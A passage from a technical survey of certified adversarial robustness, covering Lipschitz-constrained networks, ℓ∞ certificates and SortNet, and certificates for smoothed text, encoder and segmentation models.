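With d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples contains at most 1.2% of them, and any method has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

Images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data varies along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43%. When they removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary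 test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%. Much of the information that generalises well therefore lies in directions where a small perturbation can erase it.

In one sense, accuracy and robustness do conflict. Prach and Lampert trained a single architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% CRA by changing only the loss, much as Béthune and colleagues had argued. But Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images from different classes in several standard datasets are more than twice the usual perturbation size apart, so a classifier exists that is both correct and robust on all of those images. Their measurements don't show that training can find one that also works on new images. Prach and Lampert doubt that the conflict is unavoidable, mainly because human vision is usually both accurate and robust.

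Combining two classifiers can ease the trade-off in practice. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) averages the class probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one, giving the robust one a weight α. No class can lead by more than 1 in the accurate network's probabilities, so the combined prediction matches the robust network's wherever the robust network's top class leads by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 for α = 0.8. If a Lipschitz bound guarantees that lead throughout a ball, the combined prediction is certified there.

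### The ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ certificate, with the radius divided by √d for d input dimensions. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. For larger ℓ∞ radii we would want a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, usually built by requiring the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix to add up to at most 1.

Zhang and colleagues used Boolean functions to show that such networks have a severe limitation if their activations act on each number separately, as ReLU does. The OR function is a simple example. Its inputs are d numbers, each 0 or 1, and the classifier has to decide whether any of them is 1. The function max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2 is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and certifies a radius of 1/2 at every such input. A standard network cannot come close:

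1. Start with all zeros and switch on one input at a time. Switching on input i changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|, so the unit's d possible changes add up to at most 1.
2. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these units, and the absolute values of its weights also add up to at most 1. Its d possible changes therefore add up to at most 1 as well, and so do those of every later unit.
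3. The output's d changes add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/d.

For that input, the network's score has to cross zero within a change of 1/d, so either this input or the all-zero input has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d), however many layers the network has. For d = 3,072, this limit is about 0.00016, compared with the possible 0.5.

Taking a maximum avoids the problem because the maximum of two units responds fully to a change in either. With MaxMin, the sum of the changes can double at each layer, so 12 layers are enough to compute OR for 3,072 inputs.

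Each unit in SortNet, Zhang and colleagues' alternative, shifts its inputs by learned amounts, takes their absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If the largest value has all the weight, the unit computes the ℓ∞ distance to a learned point. Sorting the inputs of every unit would be slow, so during training SortNet drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The i-th largest value is then the maximum with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), so the average result is the sum of the sorted values weighted by these probabilities.

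### What a norm ball leaves out

Many harmless changes to an image are large in these norms. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 is invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.22, which is outside a certified radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Moving the object by a few pixels usually changes the image far more. The certificate does not cover such changes, nor does it cover attacks on the training data or the network's weights.

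Text needs a different distance because words and characters are discrete and sentences vary in length. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) based on the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance, and one forward pass then gives a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. If the margin divided by the constant is 2.7, no two edits can change the prediction.

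Smoothing also extends to text. *Text-CRS* (2023) includes a version with uniform noise between −λ and λ, and proves that the smoothed score is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the variables that receive the noise. For one variable, this is because shifting an interval of length 2λ by t moves a fraction t/(2λ) of it outside its old position.

The Gaussian argument also works for networks that don't output classes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies it to encoders, which turn an input into a list of features for other programs to use. It defines a robustness score between 0 and 1 and proves that a perturbation of length ε lowers the score's inverse-normal transform by at most ε/σ. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a score of 0.90 cannot fall below 0.78.

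Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and Brau and colleagues cite recent work that applies Lipschitz networks to it for medical images. In this setting, a joint Lipschitz bound can certify more than separate certificates for each pixel. To change the labels of k pixels with margins m₁, …, m_k, a perturbation has to move the scores of all of them at once. If the whole output is 1-Lipschitz, the perturbation's length must be at least

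√((m₁² + … + m_k²)/2).

Suppose all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image have a margin of 0.1. Each pixel's certified radius is 0.07, so none is individually certified at ε = 1. But a perturbation of length 1 can change at most 200 labels, so at least 824 labels stay the same.
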